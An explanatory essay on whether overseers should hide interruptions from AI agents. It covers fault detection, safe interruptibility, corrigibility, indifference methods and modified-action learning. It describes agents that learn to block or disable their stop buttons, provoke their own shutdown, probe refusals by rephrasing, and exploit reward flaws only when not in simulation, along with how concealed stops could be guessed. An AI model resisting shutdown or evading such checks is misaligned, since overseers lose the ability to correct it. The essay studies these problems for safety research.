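# Should Overseers Want AI Agents to Detect When Their Control Channels Are Interrupted?

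## What it means to interrupt an agent, and for the agent to notice

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. It may steer a robot, or run commands and send messages on a computer. The person or organization responsible for the agent, its overseer, normally keeps some way to stop it, pause it or take over. An agent can sometimes detect such an intervention because its actions stop having their usual effects or its records become inconsistent. Engineers build machines that monitor themselves for broken parts in much the same way. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, disagree about whether overseers should want agents to be able to detect interruptions that the overseers themselves cause.

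### A robot that does not move

A robot carries shelves around a warehouse. Its planning software, the agent, issues the command "move forward", but a second later the robot has not moved.

A supervisor may have pressed stop after seeing a colleague step into the aisle. Packing film may have wound round an axle and jammed a wheel. Someone who broke into the warehouse network may have sent a halt command. Or the wireless link to the supervisor's station may have dropped, causing a safety controller to cut the motors.

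The control channel is the path by which the overseer's commands reach the agent and the agent's chosen actions take effect. An "interrupted channel" can mean two different events. In the first, the supervisor presses stop, so the channel is working and someone with authority is using it. The intruder also uses a working channel, but without authority. In the second, the channel itself fails, either at the overseer's end, when the link drops, or at the wheels, when the axle jams. Strictly, an interruption is an overseer's act of stopping, pausing or redirecting an agent while it runs. An override is an interruption that replaces the agent's chosen action with another, as when the supervisor takes a handheld control and backs the robot out of the aisle.

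Real warehouse robots distinguish these events in their messages. Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a standard from the German car industry's association, a robot reports a pause in one field, an emergency stop in another, and its own faults in a list with four levels of severity, from a dirty scanner up to a robot that has lost track of its position. A robot that has dropped off the network cannot report this, so it leaves a message with the server in advance, and the server publishes the message if the robot disappears. The standard also distinguishes several kinds of interruption. A pause leaves the robot's order in place and driving resumes afterwards, a cancellation ends the order, and a mode called "intervened" lets a person steer while the robot keeps its order for later.

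### Detection, isolation and accommodation

Control engineers have standard terms for how a machine detects and handles its own faults. In *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection*, Fu and Yan (2024) divide the work into three stages. Detection establishes that a fault has occurred, isolation locates it, and accommodation takes corrective action so that the system can keep running. For an agent under oversight, detection means deciding that something has interfered with normal operation, and isolation means deciding what caused the interference.

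Detection usually rests on a residual, the difference between what a model of the machine predicts and what the machine observes. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, write it as

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

where k counts time steps, y(k) is the measured output and ŷ(k) is the output that the model predicts from the commands sent and the measurements so far. In a healthy system the residual contains only measurement noise and small estimation errors, so a detector raises a flag when r is too large for noise to explain. For a single measurement, the test that Xue and colleagues describe amounts to squaring the residual, dividing by its normal variance and comparing the result with a threshold.

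Suppose the robot's command was to drive at half a metre per second. After one second the model predicts 0.5 metres of travel, the position sensor shows none, and the residual is −0.5 metres. If the residual normally varies by about 2 centimetres, the test statistic is 0.5² / 0.02² = 625, far above a cautious threshold of 9, which corresponds to an error three times the usual size. Detection is easy here, but some interference does not change the distribution of the agent's observations, and detection theory gives conditions under which this is possible.

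All four causes produce the same −0.5, however, so isolating the cause requires more evidence. *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data* (2021) treats one fault as isolable from another when some residual responds to the first but not to the second. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) outlines a common approach, which uses a bank of residual generators, one for each fault. In the warehouse, measuring motor current would help, because a motor straining against a jammed axle draws more current than its model predicts, while a motor without power draws none. A timer on the signals from the supervisor's station would identify the lost link.

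Even for ordinary faults, the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) rates isolation, or identifying which fault occurred, as "significantly more difficult" than detection. *Fault Tolerant Control of Automotive Air Conditioning Systems using a GIMC Structure* (2017) shows one reason, using a simulated car air conditioner. Without outside disturbance, one residual responded only to the actuator fault and the other only to the sensor fault. But the filter that produced them was sensitive to disturbances, so the designers had to compute a new one.

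The supervisor and the intruder are harder still to tell apart, since in both cases the link is sound, the motors are quiet and a well-formed halt command has arrived. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, model an attack on the command line as

uᵃ = u + aᵤ

where u is the command sent, aᵤ is what the attacker adds and uᵃ is what the machine receives. An overseer's override fits the same equation. If the agent sends 0.5 metres per second and the supervisor imposes zero, aᵤ is −0.5, and it is also −0.5 if the intruder imposes zero. Nothing in the equation records who added the term, or by what right. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as a cryptographic signature or a physical key. VDA leaves security measures outside the scope of its standard and warns that a robot cannot verify the sender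 of an "instant action", the class of message that carries pause and cancel commands.

Accommodation is useful in engineering but can become a problem for oversight. *A model-free control strategy for an experimental greenhouse* (2014) contrasts it with replacing the broken part. In accommodation, the controller adjusts itself while running and preserves the main performance with some minor deterioration. Fu and Yan's system, which they tested on offshore wind turbines, accommodates sensor faults. It hides each sensor's reading in turn, predicts that reading from all the others, and substitutes the prediction if the real reading is too far off.

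Suppose the robot's drive motor has lost half its power. A fault-tolerant controller will double its commands to restore the robot's normal speed. Now suppose the motor is healthy, but the supervisor has halved every speed command because people are working in the aisle. The gap between command and motion is the same, so the controller doubles its commands again and cancels the supervisor's limit. From the supervisor's point of view, the controller is resisting, though it needs no goal of its own to do so and is only applying competent fault tolerance to the wrong cause.

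### Why the cause decides the response

After a supervisor stops a robot, it should stay stopped until the supervisor releases it. A jammed wheel needs repair or a workaround, though designers often don't let the robot choose the workaround. Under the warehouse standard, a robot that finds it cannot reach a point on its route must report this, must not try again, and must wait for the central fleet control to decide. Fu and Yan say that when too many sensors fail at once, the system should raise an alarm instead of trying to fill in all the missing readings.

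A robot should refuse an intruder's commands and report them. Halt commands are harder, because obeying a false one leaves the robot idle for a while, but refusing a real one may injure somebody. When a robot doubts the sender, it can reasonably obey a halt command anyway, report its doubt, and refuse only orders to go somewhere or pick something up.

A robot that loses its link should enter a safe state, and what counts as safe depends on the machine. The warehouse robot keeps its order and drives on to the last point that fleet control had released. Spot, a legged robot, has a stricter option, Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*. One or more stations must keep checking in, each time answering a new challenge from the robot, and the motors may stay powered only while every station meets its deadline. A station can also order an immediate power cut or have the robot sit down first. According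 to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, motor power goes off whether a station misses a check-in or checks in but denies the authority to operate. A planner that observed only that the motors were off could not tell whether the operator had walked out of range or pressed stop.

Xue and colleagues warn that confusing faults with attacks can lead to the wrong corrective action and make the damage worse. When an overseer is involved, some mistakes do more harm than others. A robot that mistakes a jam for an overseer's stop sits idle until somebody comes to look, but if it mistakes the stop for a jam, it pushes harder towards the person in the aisle. If it mistakes its supervisor for an intruder, it follows its security rules and disobeys.

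### Agents that learn, and agents that accept correction

Many agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formulation. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as the robot's position, load and battery level, and takes an action a. A transition law P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, such as one point per shelf delivered. A policy π is the rule that picks actions from states. Learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Interruptions affect this total by delaying rewards. With γ at 0.99, a ten-step pause reduces the value of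 the next delivery by roughly a tenth. Interruptions also affect the data the agent learns from. If the designer includes the pause signal in the state, the policy can take account of it; if not, the data show only that "forward" sometimes does nothing in aisle 7. Safe interruptibility means that interruptions during learning do not distort the final policy.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to allow correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or cause them. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) frame it as the question of whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix mistakes they made in designing it. They credit the term to a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and others, and connect the problem with safe interruptibility. An agent can still be safely interruptible without being corrigible. For example, a robot whose learned policy shows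 no trace of past stops may drive through the next one if its fault-tolerant controller treats the stop as a weak motor. A robot that blocks the fire exit so that someone will switch it off is not corrigible either, because it is trying to cause its own shutdown.

### Noticing afterwards, during and in advance

An agent notices, or detects, an interruption when the interference causes a change inside the agent that can affect what it does next, whether or not the agent has conscious experience. What the agent can do with the information depends heavily on timing.

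An agent may notice an interruption only after it ends. The robot restarts at 14:40, sees that its last log entry is from 14:05, and infers that it was off for 35 minutes. It can mark the gap in its records, report a late delivery or leave the episode out of its training data, but it can no longer resist that stop. An agent that notices during the interruption, for example because the residual jumps while the supervisor is still holding the button, can either comply and report the interruption or resist it.

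To predict an interruption, a robot needs a model of its overseer as well as of its wheels. It might learn that supervisors tend to halt traffic in aisle 7 at the change of shift. It could then put its load down beforehand, or avoid the halt by taking aisle 8. Acting to avert a predicted halt can be harmless. Under the warehouse standard, a robot about to run out of released route may ask fleet control for more so that it doesn't brake unnecessarily, which leaves the decision with the overseer. An agent may also have one of these abilities without the others. Fu and Yan's system can date the start of a fault from the first reading that crosses the threshold, but that date alone isn't enough to predict the next fault.

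### Four views of what overseers should want

One view is that the overseer should conceal the stop so that the robot cannot detect it. Industrial control has a similar technique called "fault hiding". *A Data-driven Adaptive Controller Reconfiguration for Fault Mitigation* (2019) describes how an extra block between the controller and a faulty machine makes the machine look healthy to the controller. A second view is that the robot should be indifferent to the stop, so that it may well notice it but neither learns from it nor acts to avoid or invite it. A third is that the robot should detect the stop, recognise it as the overseer's and report it. A fourth is that the stop should be placed where the robot's awareness makes no difference, for instance in a relay between the battery and the motors that the planning software cannot reach.

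## The case for interruptions the agent cannot notice

The case for concealment starts from how a learning agent comes to resist being stopped. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that learns by trial and error and one day, by chance, blocks the way to its own stop button. Because nobody can interrupt it, it works longer and earns more reward, and from then on it favours actions that block the button. The robot can learn this without any concept of a button, as long as runs with stops differ from runs without them in what it observes or earns. If the overseer removes that difference, the robot has nothing to learn from. It can't predict or avoid a stop that it can't tell from ordinary operation, or provoke one to get out of an unrewarding task.

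The overseer has to hide both the button and the effects of being stopped from the agent. Riedl and Harrison point out that an agent that has never sensed the button may still try locking a door and find that runs last longer when the door is locked. Designers have tried to hide these effects in very different ways.

### A forced action that looks like the agent's own

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. This lowers the average reward for a trip from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot has reason to stay indoors even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

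Their remedy changes the robot's behaviour and leaves its observations alone. When the stop signal arrives, the agent's own program temporarily switches to an "interruption policy", such as halting or stepping back from a cliff edge. The agent still observes the world as it is, including the rain. It does not observe that somebody else chose the action, because its history shows the forced action in place of its own. A residual check would not reveal the interruption either. The stuck robot had a residual of −0.5 metres because its log recorded "move forward". If the log records "stop" instead, the robot's model predicts no movement and the residual is zero.

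This works only if the designer makes the switch inside the agent, before the agent records the action. If a supervisor cuts the power at the wheels instead, the −0.5 returns. The agent must also have no other record of the action it intended. A simple learner has none, but an agent that writes out a plan before acting does. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, some learning algorithms treated this way still learn the policy that is best without interruptions.

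### A simulated world for the interrupted agent

Riedl and Harrison's own proposal hides much more from the agent. Pressing their button stops the robot's body and gives a human operator control of it. At the same moment, the software starts feeding the agent sensor data from a virtual copy of its surroundings and sending its commands to a virtual body. The agent keeps working and collecting reward in the simulation. It may sense that somebody pressed the button, but it observes no consequence, and does not observe where its real body is or that its real work has stopped.

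The designer therefore has to control everything the agent senses. The simulation must produce data in the same form as the real sensors do, and its physics must match the real world's. The agent may learn that the button is bad for it if the task is harder in the simulation, or learn to get itself interrupted if the task is easier there.

Returning the agent from the simulation is also awkward, since the operator may have left the real body far from the job. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the agent. One, which cannot learn, steers the real body back to work, while the other stays in the simulation and keeps learning. When the real body reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever encountered, the software deletes the simulated copy and transfers what it has learned to the real one.

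One experiment tested the idea in a grid world, a small board of squares where an agent earned 10 points for each step on a goal square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. Without interruptions, the agent scored 9,967. An agent that first encountered the interrupt button after training let it be pressed about 50 times a run and scored 5,655. An agent that encountered the button during training learned to walk over, disable it and walk back. This detour lost it 22 points but avoided a loss of more than 4,000, leaving it with a score of 9,945. With the simulation in place, the agent never learned to disable the button. It recorded a score of 9,967, although its body spent 263 steps either under remote control or on the way back.

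The careful return made a difference when Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one square and removed the penalty for squares other than the goal. The agent without it then disabled the button every time, and the agent with the full procedure did not. In the original layout, the agent left the button alone even without the careful return.

This is encouraging but thin evidence, as Riedl and Harrison largely concede. A grid world is trivial to simulate perfectly, and they have no proof that the method works in general. A warehouse simulation would need simulated colleagues and a simulated fleet control that respond as the real ones do. Also, when the robot returns from the simulation, the six shelves it "delivered" there are still in their original places. An agent with a delivery log would notice this, although the grid-world learner would not because it keeps no record of past deliveries.

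### Acting as if the stop could not happen

Stuart Armstrong has also worked on designs that hide nothing from the agent's senses. In the one that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call "effective disbelief", the agent has accurate beliefs but acts as if some event Z could never happen. The designer does this by paying a constant c whenever Z occurs:

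R′ = I·c + (1 − I)·R

Here R is the ordinary reward, and I is 1 if Z happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward of a plan is then

P(Z)·c + P(not Z)·V

where V is what the plan earns on average when Z does not happen. As long as the agent cannot affect the probability of Z, the first term is the same for every plan. The agent therefore ranks plans by V alone, exactly as it would if it thought Z impossible.

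Suppose the supervisor halts traffic in aisle 7 on nine shifts out of ten. A delivery through aisle 7 is worth 10 without a halt and nothing with one, while the longer route through aisle 8 is always worth 8. An ordinary robot compares an average of 1 for aisle 7 with 8 for aisle 8, and avoids aisle 7. If the designer instead replaces the delivery's value with a fixed reward c on every shift with a halt, whichever route the robot took, the averages become 0.9c + 1 for aisle 7 and 0.9c + 0.8 for aisle 8, and the robot takes aisle 7. It no longer avoids the halt, but it is late on nine shifts out of ten.

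The condition that the agent cannot affect Z is a severe one, because overseers usually press stop in response to something the agent did. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out what happens when the agent can affect the button. They gave it one utility function, or score for outcomes, for normal work (U_N) and another for shutting down (U_S):

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
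U = U_S + f if somebody does

In "Corrigibility", the agent maximizes U_N in normal operation, and U_S plus a correction f if its shutdown button is pressed. U_S rewards shutting down. The correction is the expected U_N without a press minus the expected U_S with one, so the agent values both cases equally. "Corrigibility" proves that this agent shuts down when it observes a press. Until then, it chooses exactly as a U_N agent would if it believed no press was coming.

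That second property can give the agent a reason to get its button pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, but the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The agent evaluates its plans only in cases where the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those cases, so the agent values the plan at 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. If the agent can't reach the button itself, it could commit to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that people press it. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an agent with such an "injured belief system" has an incentive to terrify its user after every setback.

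The agent also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not make even the slightest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery obeys a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might stop the agent from managing the news, but they considered its neglect of the button harder to fix.

### A generic error in place of a reason

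More recent agents often use a language model, a program that generates text, to choose which software tools to use. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes an architecture that hides its refusals from the model. The model draws up a plan, and separate code checks every step against limits that the model cannot set. If a user with authority for ordinary changes asks the agent to delete a file, the code rates deletion as too serious for that level of authority and blocks it. The code tells the model that the step failed, but not that a rule blocked it.

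Guerin and Guerin want to prevent probing, in which a model that can read its refusals rephrases a command until one version gets through. They cite attackers who adapted in this way and beat twelve defences more than 90% of the time. Their system also disguises some human interventions. An operator can send a message that holds back all steps not yet started, and the model isn't told whether a person or the system sent it.

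To keep interruptions hidden, the designer has to control every message that returns to the model, and even that may not be enough. If reading files always works and deleting them always fails, a model that reviews the results can guess the rule even when the error messages are generic. Guerin and Guerin measured their system's speed and accuracy, not whether a model could work out the rules.

A bigger difficulty is that after a failure, the system asks a model for a replacement step, which may use different settings or a different tool. Since a block looks like a fault, the system tries to work around it, just as the fault-tolerant controller doubled its commands to cancel the supervisor's speed limit. The checking code also examines the replacement, and blocks it if it rates the new command as equally serious. But the model might propose emptying the file instead of deleting it, which would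 go through if the code counts that as an ordinary write. If the model had been told that the deletion was forbidden, it would at least have a reason not to propose a workaround.

### Tests that rely on the model not noticing

Safety testers have a more ordinary reason for concealment. Some of their tests use a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Others use activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) mentions activation vectors and resampling (drawing fresh outputs from the model) among the ways a developer might make a model believe, for example, that a different company had trained it.

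A tester who wants to know how a model would ordinarily continue from edited text or activations has to assume that the model takes them for its own. If the model notices the edit, the tester may instead be measuring how it behaves when it suspects a test. Researchers have begun to measure how often models notice.

### What happens when the agent guesses

A capable agent may work out that its makers would install a hidden stop. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* imagines an AI that learns about its shutdown button by reading its own documentation, then tries to prevent anyone from pressing it. Riedl and Harrison accept a version of this objection. Their method assumes that the agent cannot inspect or change the code that reroutes its senses, and they say no guarantee is possible if it can. Guessing could make matters worse, since an agent that suspects a stop but can't locate it has reason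 to guard against every kind of stop it can think of.

The best reply comes from Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, which discusses misleading AI systems about their safety measures. Developers could tell an AI that some of what it has read about those measures is false, without saying which parts. The AI would then be uncertain rather than deceived, and Redwood Research expects this uncertainty to provide most of the benefit of deceiving it. For interruptions, developers would tell the agent that hidden stops exist, but not where or when they operate. That seems right for an individual stop, but the agent can still plan against stops in general.

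Armstrong's designs avoid this objection because the agent knows all about its button and is rewarded for disregarding it, so it has no false belief to correct. The drawback is that the agent acts as if it were misinformed even when it is well informed.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise "to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". A defender of concealment can answer that hiding stops during training keeps the agent from developing a desire to resist, and the grid-world results support this for simple learners. This answer is weaker for an agent that plans. Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and the agent can work out that reason without ever having been stopped.

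### What concealment does to trust

Hiding interruptions also gives the agent reason to doubt other things its overseers tell it. Redwood Research makes this argument most fully. People control an AI's memories and sensory inputs and already test it on invented scenarios, so the AI could reasonably distrust what they tell it. This distrust is a problem when people need the AI to believe them, for instance when they offer it something in return for evidence that its goals differ from theirs. An AI that expects endless invented scenarios may assume the offer is another one.

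Redwood Research nonetheless thinks that hiding safety measures does little harm to trust if developers stay honest about deals. It considers such deception morally acceptable where a company is otherwise trying to treat its AIs well, and suggests telling some copies of the AI about the deception so that they can object. Forethought's draft sets out rules based on a related idea. A company would reserve a pair of special tags for statements it guarantees to be honest, prevent outsiders from using them, log each use and publish a compliance report every quarter. An overseer could then use the tags to tell the AI that unannounced stops happen, while still concealing each one.

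The agent would have to believe the policy is real, and its evidence for that also comes through the developer. Forethought acknowledges that a company could fake this evidence but thinks advanced models may be able to tell. This kind of trust is hardest to maintain in the simulated world, because an agent that knows its sensors may be showing it a simulation can doubt anything it sees, including a person in the aisle waving at it to stop.

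## The case for agents that learn as if never interrupted

Overseers do not need to hide interruptions from an agent that is indifferent to them, meaning that its learning rule gives it no reason to avoid or seek them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the goal as an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted again, however often people have interrupted it before.

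Orseau and Armstrong prove that some algorithms can learn as if never interrupted, but their proof depends on how often the stop works and on which action the learning rule uses.

### A stop that sometimes fails

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption scheme by a trigger, a substitute policy and a probability. The trigger I(h) gives, for each history h of actions and observations, a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should begin. It could be 1 when a signed halt message has arrived and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ chooses the actions during the interruption, such as standing still. The probability θₜ determines how often a triggered interruption takes effect at step t. If π is the robot's own policy, the robot actually follows

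INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ·I(h)·πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ·I(h))·π(a | h)

When the button is pressed and θₜ is 0.9, the robot stands still nine times out of ten and otherwise acts as it would have without the press.

The robot needs its stop button to fail sometimes, say one time in ten, so that it can learn what a delivery in aisle 7 is worth. If a supervisor stopped it every time it entered the aisle, it would never complete a delivery there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, below 1 and let it rise slowly towards 1.

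How slowly depends on exploration. Their robot usually takes the action it currently rates best, but with probability ε it picks one at random. Two things must hold: ε must shrink to zero, so that the robot ends up acting on what it has learned, and the interrupted robot must still try every action in every state infinitely often. One schedule that achieves both is

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where n counts the robot's visits to the current state, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m actions to choose from, the chance of trying any particular one on the nth visit is at least ε(1 − θ)/m, which equals cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, and this guarantees infinitely many tries. If θ approached 1 faster, with a gap of c′/n, the chances would shrink like 1/n^1.5. Their sum would be finite, and the robot might give up on an action for good.

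Riedl and Harrison point to this slow schedule as a limitation. With c′ at 1, one press in ten still fails on the hundredth visit to a place, and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. A second schedule, θ = 1 − c′/log t, doesn't require counting visits, but after a million steps about one press in fourteen still fails. An emergency stop that fails this often would be unacceptable in a warehouse where people work. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start, but it also makes the robot's tries correspondingly rarer. This matters less if the supervisor stops the robot in aisle 7 only now and then, because the robot can learn about deliveries on the other trips. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

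### The definition of safe interruptibility

Let hₜ be the history that the interrupted robot has produced by step t. Write V^π(hₜ) for the discounted reward the robot can expect if it follows its own policy π from then on without interruption, and V*(hₜ) for the most that any policy could earn. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which

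V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0

with probability 1. That is the strong form. In the weak form, only the average of the gap over time has to vanish.

In other words, if all interruptions stopped today, the robot would do nearly as well as any robot could, even though it had learned from a history full of stops. The comparison is with the best performance possible without interruptions, because a robot that earned the most reward possible given the stops might avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this reward-maximizing policy is not safely interruptible in general.

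### Why Q-learning ignores a forced action and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and corrects the entry after every step. Q-learning uses the rule

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α)·Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α·[rₜ + γ·max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. Sarsa uses

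Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α)·Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α·[rₜ + γ·Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in brackets. Q-learning bases that estimate on the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa bases it on the action the agent takes next, which a supervisor may have forced.

A two-state example, with rewards borrowed from Orseau and Armstrong's proof, shows the difference. At the depot, the robot can sort boxes for a reward of 0.9 and stay there, or drive into aisle 7 for a reward of 1. In the aisle, it can deliver for 1 or stand still for 0, and either way it is back at the depot on the next step. The discount factor γ is 0.5. Without interruptions, the best plan is to drive and deliver in turn, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The correct table is then:

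| State | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Drive into aisle | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Depot | Sort | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 |
| Aisle | Deliver | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Aisle | Stand still | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

Now the robot drives into the aisle and the supervisor forces it to stand still. Q-learning's new estimate for driving is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as before, because delivering still has the highest value in the aisle. On the next step, the robot updates its entry for standing still, which was also already correct at 1. The robot can learn nothing from the stop except the value of standing still.

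Sarsa's estimate for driving is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because the robot stood still next. With α at 0.1, the table entry for driving drops from 2 to 1.95. If the supervisor stops half of all trips, the estimates average 1.75, which is less than the 1.9 for sorting. Once the table has settled, driving is worth 1.7 and sorting 1.8, so the robot stays at the depot. It also stays there whenever the supervisor stops more than 30% of trips. If the supervisor then left permanently, this robot would keep sorting for a value of 1.8 when it could get 2.

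Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing the action used in the brackets. Their version, "Safe-Sarsa", uses an action newly drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one that occurred. In the aisle, the robot's policy is to deliver, so the estimate for driving is 2 again. They prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong form, and that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak form. The proofs assume a finite world in which every state can be reached from every other, bounded rewards, suitably shrinking learning rates and the exploration condition. The 2017 paper *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the definition to several agents learning side by side, with a theorem that relies on the agents being able to detect interruptions.

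The example also shows that hiding a stop from a robot is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it indifferent to the stop. Both robots had the same log, which recorded "stand still" as if they had chosen it, but the Sarsa robot still learned to avoid the aisle. The Q-learning robot would have kept driving even if a lamp had lit up at every stop. It could treat "aisle with the lamp on" as a separate state, and it would learn from the rare presses that fail to stop it that delivering there is also worth 2.

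The Q-learning robot does need a log of the actions it actually carried out. If the log recorded "deliver" whenever the robot meant to deliver, delivering would seem to earn nothing half the time. Q-learning would then converge to 1.7 for driving and 1.8 for sorting, just as Sarsa does. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows more generally that when a safety filter replaces an agent's actions, the transition probabilities and rewards for the actions the agent proposes also change.

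Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted trip from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For instance, if the supervisor steps in only when a delivery is about to go wrong, the remaining data will contain mostly successes, and the robot will overrate the aisle.

### An ideal agent that can be interrupted

A table of values works only for small worlds. Orseau and Armstrong also consider an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, adapted from one by Lattimore and Hutter. It has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer program could produce. It assumes the real environment is the first on the list that fits its whole history, and acts optimally for that environment. Occasionally it explores by acting at random. At step t, the chance of starting a burst of exploration is roughly 1/(2√t), and the burst lasts log t steps.

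With θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), this agent is safely interruptible in the weak form. If it has settled on a wrong model that lowers its reward, some sequence of actions would produce an observation that the model rules out. The random bursts keep getting longer and infinitely many of them run uninterrupted, so some happen to follow that sequence, and the agent eventually discards the model. The bursts also become rare enough not to lower its average performance. Orseau and Armstrong present this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

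The counterexample holds only in principle, because no computer could run the agent and the theorem excludes environments with real randomness. The agent's exploration also poses a safety problem. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in general environments must eventually try every sequence of actions, even those that destroy it. Such an agent has no motive to cut the wire to its stop button, but it might do so while exploring.

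Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent leaves exploration to trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a large loss is possible, so it treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls below a threshold, and also at random times that become less frequent. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove that the agent's own planning never causes a simple, unprecedented event before a mentor has caused it. These results improve on a guarantee that holds only in the limit, but they assume that handovers follow a rule built into the agent, so they do not cover an overseer who takes control at will.

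### Modified-action decision processes

Overseers are not the only cause of a gap between what an agent chooses and what it does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, treat all such causes together. They take the usual model of states, actions, transitions and rewards, and add a function

P_A(a | π, s)

for the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The function can describe a supervisor's override, a worn motor or a safety filter. Because it depends on the entire policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do somewhere else before letting it proceed.

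How an algorithm responds to modifications depends on the equation it solves. Q-learning's equation doesn't contain P_A, so it learns the policy that would be best without modifications. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to every kind of modification in the model, as long as the agent still tries each action infinitely often in every state. Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action from the agent's own policy as Safe-Sarsa does, reaches the same policy.

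Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action that really occurred, takes future modifications into account but not the one affecting its current choice. It has an incentive to move to states where modifications are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch. Its equation sometimes has no solution, and Langlois and Everitt prove convergence only when one exists. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep the ones that score best. They can also learn to disable the switch, and to shape the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger an intervention. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it learns about the policy it is following. This makes it an exception to the pattern researchers had suggested, in which algorithms that learn about their own policy adapt to overrides and the others ignore them.

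One experiment offered agents a choice between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task honestly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one more point in either case. When an agent chose the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. Two other experiments used grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on the way to its goal unless it first made a detour to disable the off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves were random.

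| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | Yes | No |

The choices in the first experiment were the same in all 100 training runs. The off-switch results were less consistent because Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies during training, probably due to a fixed learning rate.

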